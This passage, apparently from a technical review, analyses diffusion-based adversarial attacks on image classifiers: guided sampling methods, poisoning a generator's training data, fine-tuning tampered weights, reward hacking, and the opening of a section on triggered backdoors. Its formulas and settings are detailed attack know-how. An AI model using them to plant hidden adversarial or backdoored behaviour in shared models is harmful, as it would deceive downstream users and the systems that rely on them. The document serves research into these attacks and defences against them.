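If σₜ is 0.1, s is 0.7 and the gradient for some pixel is 5, the shift is 0.7 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.035. In the same step, the sampler also adds random noise to that pixel, typically about 0.1. The shift is smaller than the noise, but shifts towards "cat" can add up over many steps, while the noise changes direction at random from step to step.

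DDIM adds no fresh noise, so σₜ is zero and the shift disappears. For that sampler, AdvDiff changes the noise prediction instead:

ε̂ = ε̃ − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p_f(y_a | xₜ)

Here ε̃ is the classifier-free prediction for "dog". The correction is Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance with the wrong label in place of the right one. Dai and colleagues tested the DDIM version on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

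AdvDiff presents the derivation as theoretical support that earlier attacks lacked. The derivation does support the direction of each step, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will still see a dog, because the same formula could also generate a real cat. The attack produces a dog labeled "cat" only because an ordinary classifier raises its "cat" probability in response to changes that people don't notice. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that training a classifier on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did, is a form of adversarial training. Guidance from a classifier without such training typically produces coherent pictures that get the requested label but don't show that class. AdvDiff depends on this effect, which is a defect when the goal is to generate images of the requested class.

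### The noisy steps and the starting noise

The guidance rule needs a classifier gradient at xₜ₋₁, which is very noisy for much of the run. An off-the-shelf classifier was not trained on such noisy images, so its output on them poorly predicts how it will label the finished image. Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect in the early, noisy steps, and their ImageNet settings appear to apply it only in the last fifth of the run.

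In one common setting, the factor σₜ² falls from 0.02 at the noisiest step to 0.0001 at the last, so a gradient of a given size changes the image most when it is least informative. Dai and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a separate classifier for noisy inputs. But the attacker would then follow that classifier's gradient instead of the target's, and training on noise may have made that classifier harder to fool. Collins and colleagues instead give the ordinary classifier the estimate x̂₀ of the finished image, which is blurry in the early steps but contains far less noise.

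AdvDiff's second device uses the finished picture. After a complete run, the attacker has a clean image x₀, for which the classifier's gradient is meaningful. The attacker adds this gradient to the starting noise and samples again:

x_T ← x_T + a · σ̄_T² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x₀)

The factor a is another strength setting, and σ̄_T is the weight of the noise at the last forward step. Dai and colleagues again justify the update by Bayes' rule and a straight-line approximation, this time between x₀ and x_T. This is much harder to accept than the approximation within one denoising step, because a straight line is a good approximation only over short distances, and x_T is far from x₀ since it retains almost nothing of the image. The update also moves each element of the noise as though it were the same element of the finished picture, much as ACA does with its skip gradient.

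The technique may still be useful for choosing the next starting point. Repeating it raised the success rate against an accurate classifier, but too many rounds disturbed the noise and made the images worse. Guidance during denoising already succeeded so often that Dai and colleagues needed only five rounds on ImageNet. Very large settings ruin the images, which had noisy textures with s at 10 and were noisy throughout with a at 10.

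### What the 99.8% measures

AdvDiff had a white-box success rate of 99.8% against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and 99.9% against the related WideResNet50-2. An older method that builds unrestricted adversarial examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier type of image generator, reached 96.8% to 99.3% on ResNet-50, depending on the GAN. AutoAttack, a standard suite of pixel attacks, reached 95.1%.

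The success rate includes images that received any wrong label, although AdvDiff aims for a particular one. The attacker also gets five attempts, because each round produces a finished image and the algorithm keeps one that received the target label. A rate close to 100% is therefore less surprising than it would be for a single run.

A generated image is adversarial only if a person still sees the intended class in it. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for handwritten digits that had turned into a different digit. The participants marked 102 of 1,000 AdvDiff images, compared with 425 of 1,000 from the GAN method. About a tenth of AdvDiff's digits may therefore not have been adversarial examples, because the person and the classifier agreed. Digits are especially prone to this problem, since changing a few pixels can turn one into another. For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues relied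 on automatic quality scores, which don't measure whether a person would recognize the intended class.

Dai and colleagues also tested an untargeted version, which lowers the probability of "dog" without choosing a replacement. It succeeded on 99.5% of images and fooled other classifiers considerably more often than the targeted version, but the pictures were worse. They attribute the lower quality to sampling away from a class, which ordinary generation never does.

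### PGD during denoising

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also attacks during denoising. Earlier methods perturb a generator's latent code, which can visibly distort the subject and make the image's class unclear. To avoid this, AdvDiffuser makes PGD changes at each denoising step. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, it changes the predicted clean image and protects the main subject using a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that matter most for the label.

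Dai and colleagues object that denoising removes much of a PGD perturbation, so the attacker has to use a larger one, which lowers image quality. AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff both follow a classifier's gradient, so the disagreement is mostly about the size and form of the step. PGD, which AdvDiffuser uses, takes a step of fixed size within a bound, whereas AdvDiff scales the gradient to the noise level. When Dai and colleagues implemented AdvDiffuser themselves, it succeeded on 95.4% of images against ResNet-50.

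Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) got very different results in *VENOM*, a later test that rebuilt both methods on Stable Diffusion with DDIM sampling. AdvDiff succeeded on 98.8% of images and AdvDiffuser on only 31.4%. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong thing for an ambiguous class name such as "drake", so they had kept only 466 of ImageNet's 1,000 names. Even with these names, ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 72% of the images that Stable Diffusion produced without any attack. If any wrong label counts as a success, the unattacked generator would have scored 28%, and AdvDiffuser barely improved on that. The two tests used different generators, so the result is better evidence of how fragile AdvDiffuser is than of how well it can perform.

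### VENOM: knowing when to stop

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' own method, VENOM, takes a text prompt, so the attacker can describe a scene as well as name a class. After a denoising step, it decodes the latent into a picture, computes the classifier's gradient and adds a running average of recent gradients to the latent:

vₜ = 0.5 · vₜ₊₁ + 0.5 · gₜ

Here gₜ is the current gradient and vₜ is the average, which the attack multiplies by a strength factor before applying it. Averaging smooths out gradients that change direction from step to step.

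VENOM also turns guidance on and off during sampling. It stops guiding once the classifier gives the partly denoised image the target label, and resumes if further denoising restores the correct label. After two failed runs, it keeps guidance on. AdvDiff has no such check within a run, so it continues guiding even after the image fools the classifier.

The switch mattered most for image quality. Without the switch or the averaging, FID was 36.1; the averaging alone lowered it to 32.5, and the switch alone to 15.1. The success rate stayed between 98.8% and 99.8% in every combination. Much of the visible damage in plain guidance therefore seems to come from steps the attack did not need.

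Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues warn that damaged images inflate success rates. In their comparison, nearly half of the images from AdvDiffuser and from SD-NAE, which optimises the prompt's embedding, were invalid, and some of AdvDiff's images were strongly distorted. They conclude that only the white-box rate is reliable unless people filter out such images. That seems to overstate the white-box rate's reliability, because the attacked classifier can mislabel a ruined picture of a dog as easily as any other classifier can.

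### NatADiff: borrowing features from the wrong class

Collins and colleagues criticise plain guidance for a different reason, arguing that it produces little more than an ordinary pixel attack on a generated picture. In their account, the diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images and the classifier pulls it towards the target label, so the sample settles where it can most easily satisfy both, in a small region of adversarial images right beside an ordinary one. When they generated the same picture with and without guidance, the difference was small.

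NatADiff aims for errors that classifiers make on real photographs. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea, for example, may mislabel a shark lying on sand. Collins and colleagues therefore add material from the wrong class, using the diffusion model itself. Let v_y be the change in the noise prediction when the prompt names the true class, and v_both the change when the prompt names both classes, such as "banana and burger". Before any classifier guidance, the noise prediction becomes

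ε + (1 − m) · ω · v_y + m · ρ · v_both

The numbers ω and ρ set the strength of the two prompts, and m sets the weight of the second. Collins and colleagues start with m = 0.2. With m = 0, the formula reduces to AdvDiff's plain guidance.

They still use a classifier gradient, but average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the estimated picture. Fine perturbations that work only at one exact position tend to cancel out, and the remaining gradient favours visible features of the target class. At some steps, NatADiff also adds noise again and repeats the denoising, so that the diffusion model can repair the picture. If a run fails, the attacker tries again with stronger settings.

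On ResNet-50, NatADiff succeeded on 96.9% of images when the target class was random and 99.3% when the target's name was close in meaning to the true class. Plain guidance did slightly better in both cases, but NatADiff's images fooled other classifiers more often.

Its method makes the correct label harder to establish, though. A burger with some features of a banana may still be a burger to most people, but if it has enough of them, a classifier that labels it a banana is no longer clearly wrong. Collins and colleagues count every misclassified sample as a success. They acknowledge that in one case, with random targets and a large vision transformer as the surrogate, artefacts in the pictures inflated the success rate.

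In *SemDiff*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) are also concerned about unnatural images, which they blame on optimising intermediate noise. They instead search over semantic attributes in a deeper representation inside the diffusion network, again without a given clean image.

### ScoreAdv: an optional photograph

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, keep AdvDiff's guidance rule and its feedback into the starting noise, and let the attacker add a reference photograph. They first compute a map m of the regions that matter most to the classifier's correct label. To do so, they mask the photograph with each of the classifier's internal activation maps and record the resulting score, so they need no gradient for this part. At each denoising step they then blend in a noisy copy of the photograph:

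xₜ₋₁ = (1 − m) · x̃ₜ₋₁ + m · x_refₜ₋₁

Here x̃ₜ₋₁ is the latent after adversarial guidance, and x_refₜ₋₁ is the reference photograph at the same noise level. Where m is 1, the photograph replaces the guided latent. The dog's face may therefore come almost unchanged from the photograph, while the attack alters the parts of the picture that the map marks as less important.

Huang and Tang also adapt the method to face recognition, where the aim is to match a chosen person. Here they compute the gradient from the predicted clean image because, they argue, recognition models train on clean images. Ordinary classifiers also train on clean images, but Huang and Tang's rule for attacking them uses the noisy latent.

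ScoreAdv succeeded on 97.6% of images against ResNet-50 and on 100% against VGG-19, an older classifier. The white-box results of the three follow-ups are below, each alongside the result for AdvDiff or plain guidance in the same test.

| Method | Main addition to plain guidance | Success on ResNet-50 | AdvDiff in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM | Averaged gradients and a switch | 99.2% | 98.8% |
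| NatADiff, random target | Features of the wrong class | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| NatADiff, similar target | Features of the wrong class | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| ScoreAdv | An optional reference photograph | 97.6% | 92.1% |

AdvDiff's white-box success rate ranges from 92.1% to 99.9% across these tests, which used different settings. That range is wider than most of the gaps between methods, so white-box success is no longer a useful way to rank them.

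### One formula for both kinds of attack

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an attack as drawing a sample from a probability distribution. Their target distribution is a product:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_dis(x) · p_vic(x)

The "victim" factor p_vic is high where the classifier gives the wrong label, and the "distance" factor p_dis is high near the original image. If p_dis is a bell curve centered on the original image, the attack resembles a pixel attack with a penalty on squared distance. p_dis can also be a generative model, in which case an image counts as near if it shows much the same thing as the original, even if most of its pixels have changed.

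The gradient of the product's logarithm is a sum of two gradients, one from the generative model and one from the classifier. AdvDiff's rule has the same form but uses the whole class "dog" instead of one dog photograph. The formula therefore covers both attacks on a given image and attacks from noise, which differ in how widely p_dis spreads.

In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) use that freedom to attack a "concept", such as one particular corgi in any pose or place. They started with five or six photographs of each of 26 objects, generated 30 more pictures of each, and fine-tuned a diffusion model on the enlarged set. They then sampled with guidance towards 30 target classes, drawing ten samples for each of the 780 object-class pairs and keeping the best of each ten.

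Against ResNet-50, the concept attack made the target label the top prediction in 97.8% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the 2023 method, which uses the same procedure with one photograph per object. These rates count only the exact target label, so they are harder to reach than AdvDiff's 99.8%. In a user study of whether the pictures preserved the original object, the concept attack scored 0.97 when the attacker chose the least extreme of the successful samples and 0.88 with the most extreme. The single-photograph method scored 0.80.

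This happens because a wider p_dis overlaps more with p_vic. If the attacker must reproduce one photograph of the corgi, hardly any version of it will look like the target class to a robust classifier, but among all possible photographs of the corgi, some will come close. Zhang and colleagues prove that widening p_dis brings it closer to p_vic if samples from p_vic lie farther from the concept's centre than samples from p_dis do. A p_dis wide enough to violate this condition no longer describes the corgi, and the proof does not cover it.

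### Attacking without a classifier

All these methods need the gradient of some classifier. In the no-box setting, which Li, Guo and Chen (2020) defined in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, the attacker cannot inspect the target, query it or obtain its training data, and can only collect a few images of the kind the target classifies. They trained small surrogate models on a few dozen images, and attacks crafted on these models lowered the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.4%.

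Dai's group replaced the collected images with generated ones. According to Beerens and Higham, the attacker uses the diffusion model to create a synthetic dataset, then trains a classifier, itself a type of diffusion model, on that dataset. This classifier can then supply the adversarial guidance. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because an attacker who asks the generator for dogs already knows the images should be labeled "dog".

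The attack's weak point is that the generator's images of a class may not match the target system's definition of it. If the generator produces a male duck for "drake" but the target uses that label for something else, the surrogate classifier learns the wrong boundary. A high success rate against the surrogate also proves little, because the attacker's goal is to fool the real target, and the images may not transfer to it.

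### Is a steered sampler an embedded attack?

Beerens and Higham place AdvDiff, the probabilistic method, VENOM and the no-box method in the embedded family because these methods change how a model samples from noise or responds to prompts. They describe AdvDiff as poisoning the generation pipeline and argue that such methods avoid inverting and optimising each image separately.

The scheme shows that there may be no original photograph for comparison. But the word "embedded" suggests that the adversarial behaviour is part of the model, and in AdvDiff it is not. Someone who downloads the same diffusion model and runs the ordinary sampler gets ordinary pictures of dogs. The attacker has to run the altered sampler, with a classifier attached, for every picture. In *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), by contrast, the training data contains the attack, and the trained generator produces new adversarial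 images on its own.

The starting point does not separate the families cleanly either. VENOM can begin from noise or from the DDIM inversion of a photograph, and ScoreAdv can also take a photograph. The 2023 probabilistic method always centres on a given image, so by Beerens and Higham's description it belongs with the image-specific attacks. It also changes the model's weights, because it fits the diffusion model to that image before sampling. In their abstract, Beerens and Higham distinguish CRAFTed-Diffusion both from attacks on specific images and from attacks that adjust the generation process, which comes close to treating steered sampling as a separate category.

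Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey of June 2026 classifies attacks by the role of the diffusion model. The model may be a generator that the attacker trains, a frozen model whose latent the attacker perturbs, a frozen model that the attacker guides, a model used off the shelf, a tool that only renders pictures, or the target of the attack. DiffAttack falls under latent perturbation and AdvDiff under guidance. Both can run on an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion, so inspecting the weights would not reveal either attack.

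The survey's scheme doesn't show who runs the model or whether an attack involves a particular photograph. Its guidance group is also broader than the name suggests, since it includes SemDiff, which searches a latent space, and APA, which trains extra weights for each photograph. "Trained generator" is one of the six roles but not one of the four groups into which the survey sorts attacks on image classifiers, so a generator that someone has tampered with and put online has no obvious place in those groups.

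Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues instead sort attacks by what the adversarial image has to preserve: one image, one identity or a whole class. They put DiffAttack and ACA under single images, AdvDiff and NatADiff under classes, and AdvDiffuser under both. This scheme is the most useful for deciding whether an attack succeeded, because it is based on what a person should still recognise. It does not cover the weights or the sampler.

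For someone who downloads a generator, steered sampling as published is closer to an image-specific attack. An attacker could build it into the generator by distributing the sampling code with the model, so that the victim runs the guidance unknowingly. But the code would have to include a classifier and compute its gradients while generating each picture, and anyone who read the code could find this. To hide the behaviour from such a reader, the attacker would have to move it into the model's weights.

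## How can adversarial behaviour be trained into a model without a trigger?

An attacker can build adversarial behaviour into a generator's weights by poisoning the data used for normal training, or by fine-tuning an already trained generator, such as Stable Diffusion, against a classifier. Beerens and Higham have tried both methods, the first on handwritten digits and the second on photographic images.

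### Training on adversarial digits

For *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens and two co-authors trained a small classifier that correctly labelled 99.02% of the test images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They then ran PGD on each of the 60,000 training images for up to 1,000 steps, counting any wrong label as a success. Each image had 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the perturbation could have a Euclidean length of at most 2. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel by about 0.07 (2/√784), or 18 of the 255 brightness levels. PGD fooled the classifier on 86.5% of the images, producing 51,918 adversarial digits.

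They then trained a diffusion model on these digits alone, with their original labels. If the classifier took a perturbed 3 for an 8, the image still went into training as a 3. The objective was the usual denoising loss, with the label y as an extra input:

minimise ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x_adv + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t, y)‖²

The classifier does not appear in this formula. The network learns the adversarial pattern the same way it learns the shape of a 3, because both are regular features of the images labelled "3".

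The model trained on poisoned data generated 100 new images of each digit, and the classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested one, including all of the nines. When the same kind of model was trained on clean digits, the classifier gave 99.5% of its images the requested label, so the errors come from the poisoned data and not from badly drawn digits.

The team removed PGD's failures from the training set, so every image the generator learned from was adversarial. The generator's 93.6% success rate is therefore a drop of about six points from its training data, not an improvement on PGD's 86.5%.

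The generator also reproduced the kinds of error that the PGD images caused. For each digit, the team counted how often the classifier chose each of the ten labels for the PGD images and for the generated ones, then correlated the two sets of counts. The correlations ranged from 0.79 for threes to 0.98 for fives, and seven of the ten digits were at 0.90 or above. The generator never received the classifier's wrong labels for its training images. Apparently the perturbations that make the classifier read a 3 as an 8 differ enough from those that make it read a 3 as a 5 for the generator to learn both, in about the right proportions.

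It is less certain that people would still read the generated digits correctly. The paper prints 100 examples of each digit but reports no test with human readers, and in Dai and colleagues' test of AdvDiff, people thought that about a tenth of the digits had changed. The paper measures image quality with a version of FID that uses features from the attacked classifier. This score rose steadily as the share of poisoned data increased, as expected when the attack targets those features. The fully poisoned model scored about the same as the PGD images themselves, which is good evidence that the generator imitates PGD images but little evidence about whether people can read the digits.

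### Poisoning only part of the data

An attacker will rarely control a whole training set, so the team also trained models in which only some of the images were adversarial.

| Share of training images poisoned | Generated images that the classifier mislabelled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16.8% |
| 40% | 35.4% |
| 60% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 72.8% |
| 100% | 93.6% |

*Deceptive Diffusion* explains the near-proportional rise by assuming that every training image carries equal weight. If a partly poisoned model behaved like the clean model some of the time and like the fully poisoned one the rest of the time, the first four figures would be 19%, 38%, 56% and 75%. The measured values are only two or three points lower, so the model seems to learn clean and adversarial digits as two varieties of the same class. If it had blended them into digits with a weakened perturbation, errors would probably be rare at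 low poisoning levels and rise suddenly at higher ones.

The share of adversarial outputs roughly matches the share of poisoned training data, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the data can expect about 1% of the outputs to be adversarial. That is hardly more than the clean model's error rate. The attack is more plausible against small shared datasets that people download for fine-tuning than against billions of images scraped from the web.

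### Would poisoned data work on Stable Diffusion?

The MNIST model works directly on pixels. In Stable Diffusion, a poisoned photograph first passes through the autoencoder, which may discard a faint perturbation before the diffusion network trains on it. The version of the paper published in 2025 still lists other kinds of image data as future work.

Research on watermarks offers some indirect evidence, since a watermark is also a faint pattern repeated across many images. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a generator trained on marked images reproduces it in its own output. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found that existing watermarks for diffusion models were not radioactive, because either the encoder erased them or they disappeared during the noising and denoising of training. According to *HMARK* (2025), this happens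 because diffusion models learn what images show, so they tend to pick up marks that alter the content and may miss marks placed in a space the new model does not learn.

*SERUM* (2026) shows that a faint signal can survive the latent space. It trained other generators on watermarked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. At a 1% false positive rate, its detector found the watermark in 52% of outputs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the model was tuned with LoRA, in 77% when the whole model was fine-tuned, and in 97% of outputs from SANA, a different generator. But an adversarial perturbation has to stay strong enough to change a label, while a watermark only has to leave a detectable trace.

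Visible patterns survive the autoencoder more easily. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended a logo into training images without mentioning it in the captions, then fine-tuned SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, on the result. When prompts did not mention a logo, it still appeared in 10.5% of the generated images if a quarter of the training images carried it, in 25.6% if half did and in 45% if all did. These rates are only about half the poisoned share, whereas on MNIST the two nearly matched. Models trained on the poisoned model's output also reproduced the logo. The logo is aimed at viewers rather than a classifier, so these images are not adversarial examples, but they show that poisoning without a trigger works on modern text-to-image models, at least for content that the autoencoder preserves. It also requires many more poisoned images than poisoning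 with a trigger. When Jang and colleagues tied the logo to a phrase in the prompt, poisoning 5% of the images gave a rate of 45.5%.

### Fine-tuning towards a wrong label

An attacker who already has a trained generator can use a classifier's gradient to adjust its weights, without a poisoned dataset. A team at Google DeepMind did this before Beerens and Higham, though as a demonstration and not as an attack. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a general method for tuning a diffusion model to score highly on any measure that has a gradient. DRaFT generates an image, scores it, and passes the score's gradient back through the sampling steps to update a LoRA. The score is usually a prediction of how much people will like the image.

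In one experiment, Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion to raise the log-probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "cat", while the prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The tuned model drew animals that mostly kept their shape but had cat-like textures, which they took as a sign that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape. They showed example pictures but gave no success rate. The pictures are not stealthy, because the textures are plainly visible, and some people might hesitate over the correct label.

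### CRAFTed-Diffusion step by step

Beerens and Higham aimed for the same effect with much smaller changes. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 separately for each of ten ImageNet classes, which gave them ten tampered models. In the model for the tench, a freshwater fish, every training round begins with eight random latents and the prompt "Photo of a tench". The model runs 20 DDIM steps with ordinary classifier-free guidance. For the first ten steps the attacker records no gradients. At each of the last ten, the attacker computes x̂₀, the current estimate of the finished image, and gives it to Inception-v3. The loss is the log-probability of the correct label y:

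L = log p_f(y | x̂₀)

Lowering L makes the classifier less likely to recognise the fish. Eight latents with ten steps each give 80 estimated images per round, and the attacker sums their gradients with respect to the denoising network's weights.

Unlimited fine-tuning on this loss could ruin the pictures, so the weights θ have to stay within a Euclidean distance η = 0.05 of the original weights θ₀. Two projections enforce this. Let d = θ − θ₀ be the change so far. Once its length exceeds 98% of η, the attacker removes the part of the gradient g that lies along d:

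g̃ = g − (⟨g, d⟩ / ‖d‖²) · d

After the update, if the weights have still left the permitted ball, the second projection pulls them back to its surface:

θ ← θ₀ + η · (θ − θ₀) / ‖θ − θ₀‖

For example, a network might have only two weights, the first of which has already moved by the full 0.05 while the second has not moved, so d = (0.05, 0). If the gradient is (3, 4), the first projection leaves (0, 4), and the update changes only the second weight. If the update moves that weight by 0.01, the total change becomes (0.05, 0.01), which has a length of 0.051, and the second projection shrinks it to about (0.049, 0.010). The weights can keep changing, but the total change never exceeds 0.05 in length. The second projection would enforce this limit by itself, but the first stops the optimiser from building up momentum in a direction that the limit will cancel.

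The limit is tight because the denoising network has more than 800 million weights, so a total distance of 0.05 amounts to a typical change of less than two millionths per weight. The optimiser, AdamW, moves most weights by roughly the learning rate in its first update, whatever the size of the gradient. At the learning rate used here, 10⁻⁶, that update alone would cover more than half the permitted distance, so the model probably reaches the limit within a few updates and spends the rest of its training on the surface of the ball. The effect of such small changes resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of FGSM, in which many tiny shifts add up.

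### Why only the late steps?

Beerens and Higham reason that the early denoising steps determine a picture's shape and content, while the later ones fill in details, which matter more for fooling a classifier. The later steps also give the classifier a sharper x̂₀.

DRaFT provides a further reason to pass the gradient through only the last few sampling steps. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise a score that predicts human preference, and varied how many steps the gradient passed through. The untuned model scored 0.270. Tuning raised this to 0.303 when the gradient passed through all 50 steps, 0.343 with the last ten, 0.350 with the last five and 0.347 with the last step alone. They found that gradients explode over long chains, which makes training unstable. Using fewer steps therefore gave better scores, and it also took less computation.

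Training on gradients from only the late steps can still affect the early ones, because the same network performs all 20 steps of CRAFTed-Diffusion, and whoever downloads the tampered model runs the altered weights from the first step. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching their LoRA on partway through sampling. Although they had trained it on only the last few steps, it had to be active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps before the pictures changed substantially. Leaving out the early gradients can therefore only partly keep the semantic structure intact, although Beerens and Higham write that it does so. The limit on the weights probably does more to protect the composition.

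### An uneven attack

The table gives Beerens and Higham's results, based on 100 images per class. Accuracy is the share of images that Inception-v3 labelled correctly. FID compares a tampered model's images with the clean model's, and the last column gives the scores for the same class from the nine models that attack other classes.

| Attacked class | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, tampered model | FID, tampered model | FID, other nine models |
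|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.90 | 0.03 | 90 | 30–48 |
| English springer | 0.98 | 0.28 | 104 | 37–52 |
| Cassette player | 0.42 | 0.26 | 76 | 47–58 |
| Chain saw | 0.94 | 0.87 | 125 | 83–96 |
| Church | 0.94 | 0.83 | 50 | 24–36 |
| French horn | 1.00 | 0.98 | 70 | 45–53 |
| Garbage truck | 0.87 | 0.75 | 68 | 42–55 |
| Gas pump | 0.62 | 0.40 | 75 | 49–65 |
| Golf ball | 0.97 | 0.81 | 105 | 38–61 |
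| Parachute | 0.69 | 0.63 | 54 | 29–39 |

Mean accuracy falls from 0.833 to 0.584, but the effect varies widely between classes. The abstract describes misclassification "at a high rate", which is true only of the tench and the springer. These two classes account for nearly two thirds of the total drop. For the other eight, average accuracy falls from 0.806 to 0.691. The French horn model fooled the classifier on two images out of 100.

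Some of the smaller drops are still real. The parachute model classified only six fewer parachute images correctly, but that put its accuracy on them at 0.63, while the other nine models all stayed between 0.69 and 0.74.

The attack can also reduce accuracy on classes it does not target. The chain saw model lowered accuracy on chain saws by 7 points and on cassette players by 13, from 0.42 to 0.29. Cassette players were already the least recognisable class generated by the clean model, so many of these images may lie close to a decision boundary, where even a small disturbance can change the label.

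Beerens and Higham suggest that some classes need a larger change in the weights, which could damage the pictures. The loss may also contribute. Its gradient with respect to the classifier's score for the correct label is 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label. An image the classifier recognises with 99% confidence has a gradient of 0.01, while one that already fools it, with p at 5%, has a gradient of 0.95. The images that don't yet fool the classifier therefore have the least influence on the update. This can't be the whole explanation, because the springer started at 0.98 and fell to 0.28.

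### Do the pictures look unchanged?

Beerens and Higham describe the tampered model's images as visually indistinguishable from the original model's. They base this claim on their own comparison of example images made from the same starting noise, and on two measurements that give the claim little support.

One is FID, on which the attacked classes score between 50 and 125, where identical pictures would score zero. These scores are high next to those published for good generators, but they come from only 100 images, and FID is biased upwards in small samples. *Deceptive Diffusion* matched sample sizes to avoid this bias. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison because its scores come from equally small samples. Every attacked class scores higher than that class does in any of the other nine models, so the attack changes the images' features by more than the sample size explains.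 Some of that change may be invisible to people, though, because FID relies on the type of network under attack.

The other measurement is the distance between the two models' images for the same starting noise, which Beerens and Higham put at about 0.005 to 0.085. They call it a Euclidean distance, but it must be some kind of average. At 768 × 768 pixels with three colours, a true Euclidean distance of 0.085 would disappear when the image is rounded to 8 bits, so it could not change the classifier's output. If the measurement is a root mean square on a scale from 0 to 1, the tench's value of 0.036 means a typical change of 9 brightness levels out of 255. If it is a mean square, the typical change is nearer 50 levels, which people would notice. The distance for French horns is 0.27, which is outside the stated range and by far the largest of any class, although the attack barely worked on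 them. A blind test in which people compare the two models' pictures would be more convincing than either measurement.

### Can the attacker choose the wrong label?

The abstract of CRAFTed-Diffusion also says that the misclassification "can be targeted to specific output classes", but the published loss has no target class. It contains only the correct label y and pushes images away from it, towards whichever other label is easiest to reach. In the experiments, the attacker chooses only which class the classifier will fail to recognise. The results show how often the classifier's label was correct, but not which wrong labels it gave.

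Aiming at a chosen label y_a would take a different loss, −log p_f(y_a | x̂₀). DRaFT used this loss in its experiment with cats, so the approach can work, but the cat-like textures suggest that it needs more visible changes. Whether it would succeed within a weight distance of 0.05 is unknown. This uncertainty matters for one of the threats that Beerens and Higham describe, in which every picture of some category gets flagged as inappropriate and sets off a moderation system. Pushing pictures of churches away from "church" would not normally get them flagged, so the attacker would have to push them towards the label that the system acts on.

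No replication or direct follow-up of CRAFTed-Diffusion seems to have appeared by December 2026. The evidence for it therefore consists of tests with ten models, one base generator and one classifier, which was both the target of the attack and the tool used to measure its success.

### Tampering by accident

A generator can also learn adversarial behaviour without an attacker. Developers routinely fine-tune generators to score well with a network that predicts human preference, and sometimes the score rises while the pictures get worse, a failure known as reward hacking. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats this as a form of adversarial attack. The generator learns to make small changes that raise the score without improving the picture, just as CRAFTed-Diffusion makes small changes that lower a classifier's confidence.

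Their remedy is to replace the score r(x) with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

r̃(x) = min r(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ρ

If a picture scores well only because of a fragile pattern, some nearby picture will lack the pattern and score badly, so the generator gains little from producing it. While tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, Kim and Sim measured how far the score fell among nearby pictures. The larger the fall, the lower the pictures scored with two other preference models (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). But these quantities were measured over the course of training, and quantities that drift during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. Better evidence is that tuning on r̃ also improved the scores from the other models, while tuning on r made them worse.

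An image that fools a preference model may not fool a classifier, so this isn't evidence that ordinary fine-tuning produces adversarial examples in the strict sense. It does make tampering harder to detect, because odd responses from a scoring network don't prove that anyone intended them.

### Possible benign uses

*Deceptive Diffusion* proposes using such generators to supply data for adversarial training. A generator can produce any number of adversarial images, including for classes with few real examples, such as rare conditions in medical imaging. The paper also suggests that it could supply kinds of misclassification that are otherwise hard to find, but the digit experiment gives little support for this because the generator largely reproduced PGD's pattern of errors. The paper does not train a classifier on the generated images, so the benefit for adversarial training is untested.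 Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues computes new examples against the classifier as it changes, whereas a generator trained on attacks against the old classifier would keep producing the old attacks.

Beerens and Higham suggest using CRAFTed-Diffusion for watermarking, much as mapmakers add fictitious streets to catch copiers. An owner who suspects that someone has copied a model would generate pictures of tench with the suspected copy and check whether Inception-v3 recognises them. The published figures suggest that very few images could be enough. Inception-v3 fails to recognise 10% of the clean model's tench, so three failures in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries, while the tampered model would produce them about 91% of the time. The French horn model would be useless for this, because its accuracy is only two points below the clean model's.

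A generator from another developer might also draw tench badly, so the owner would need several attacked classes to rule out coincidence. The mark also harms honest users, because any system built on that classifier will misclassify their pictures of tench. A watermark like *SERUM* avoids this problem because it detects a signal that does not have to make any classifier fail.

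## How does a triggered backdoor in a diffusion model work?

Beerens and Higham's tampered tench model produces misclassified images for everyone who asks for a tench, so a buyer who tests it on tench can notice the problem. A backdoored model would pass that test because it makes ordinary images unless someone supplies the trigger. When the backdoor is in the denoising network, the trigger is usually a pattern in the starting noise, such as a grey square.

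### Two forward processes, one network

An ordinary diffusion model learns to undo one forward process, which turns training images into pure noise. To plant a backdoor, the attacker defines a second forward process that starts from a target picture and ends in noise containing the trigger, then trains a single network to undo both. The trained network generates ordinary pictures from pure noise but produces the target when the noise contains the trigger.

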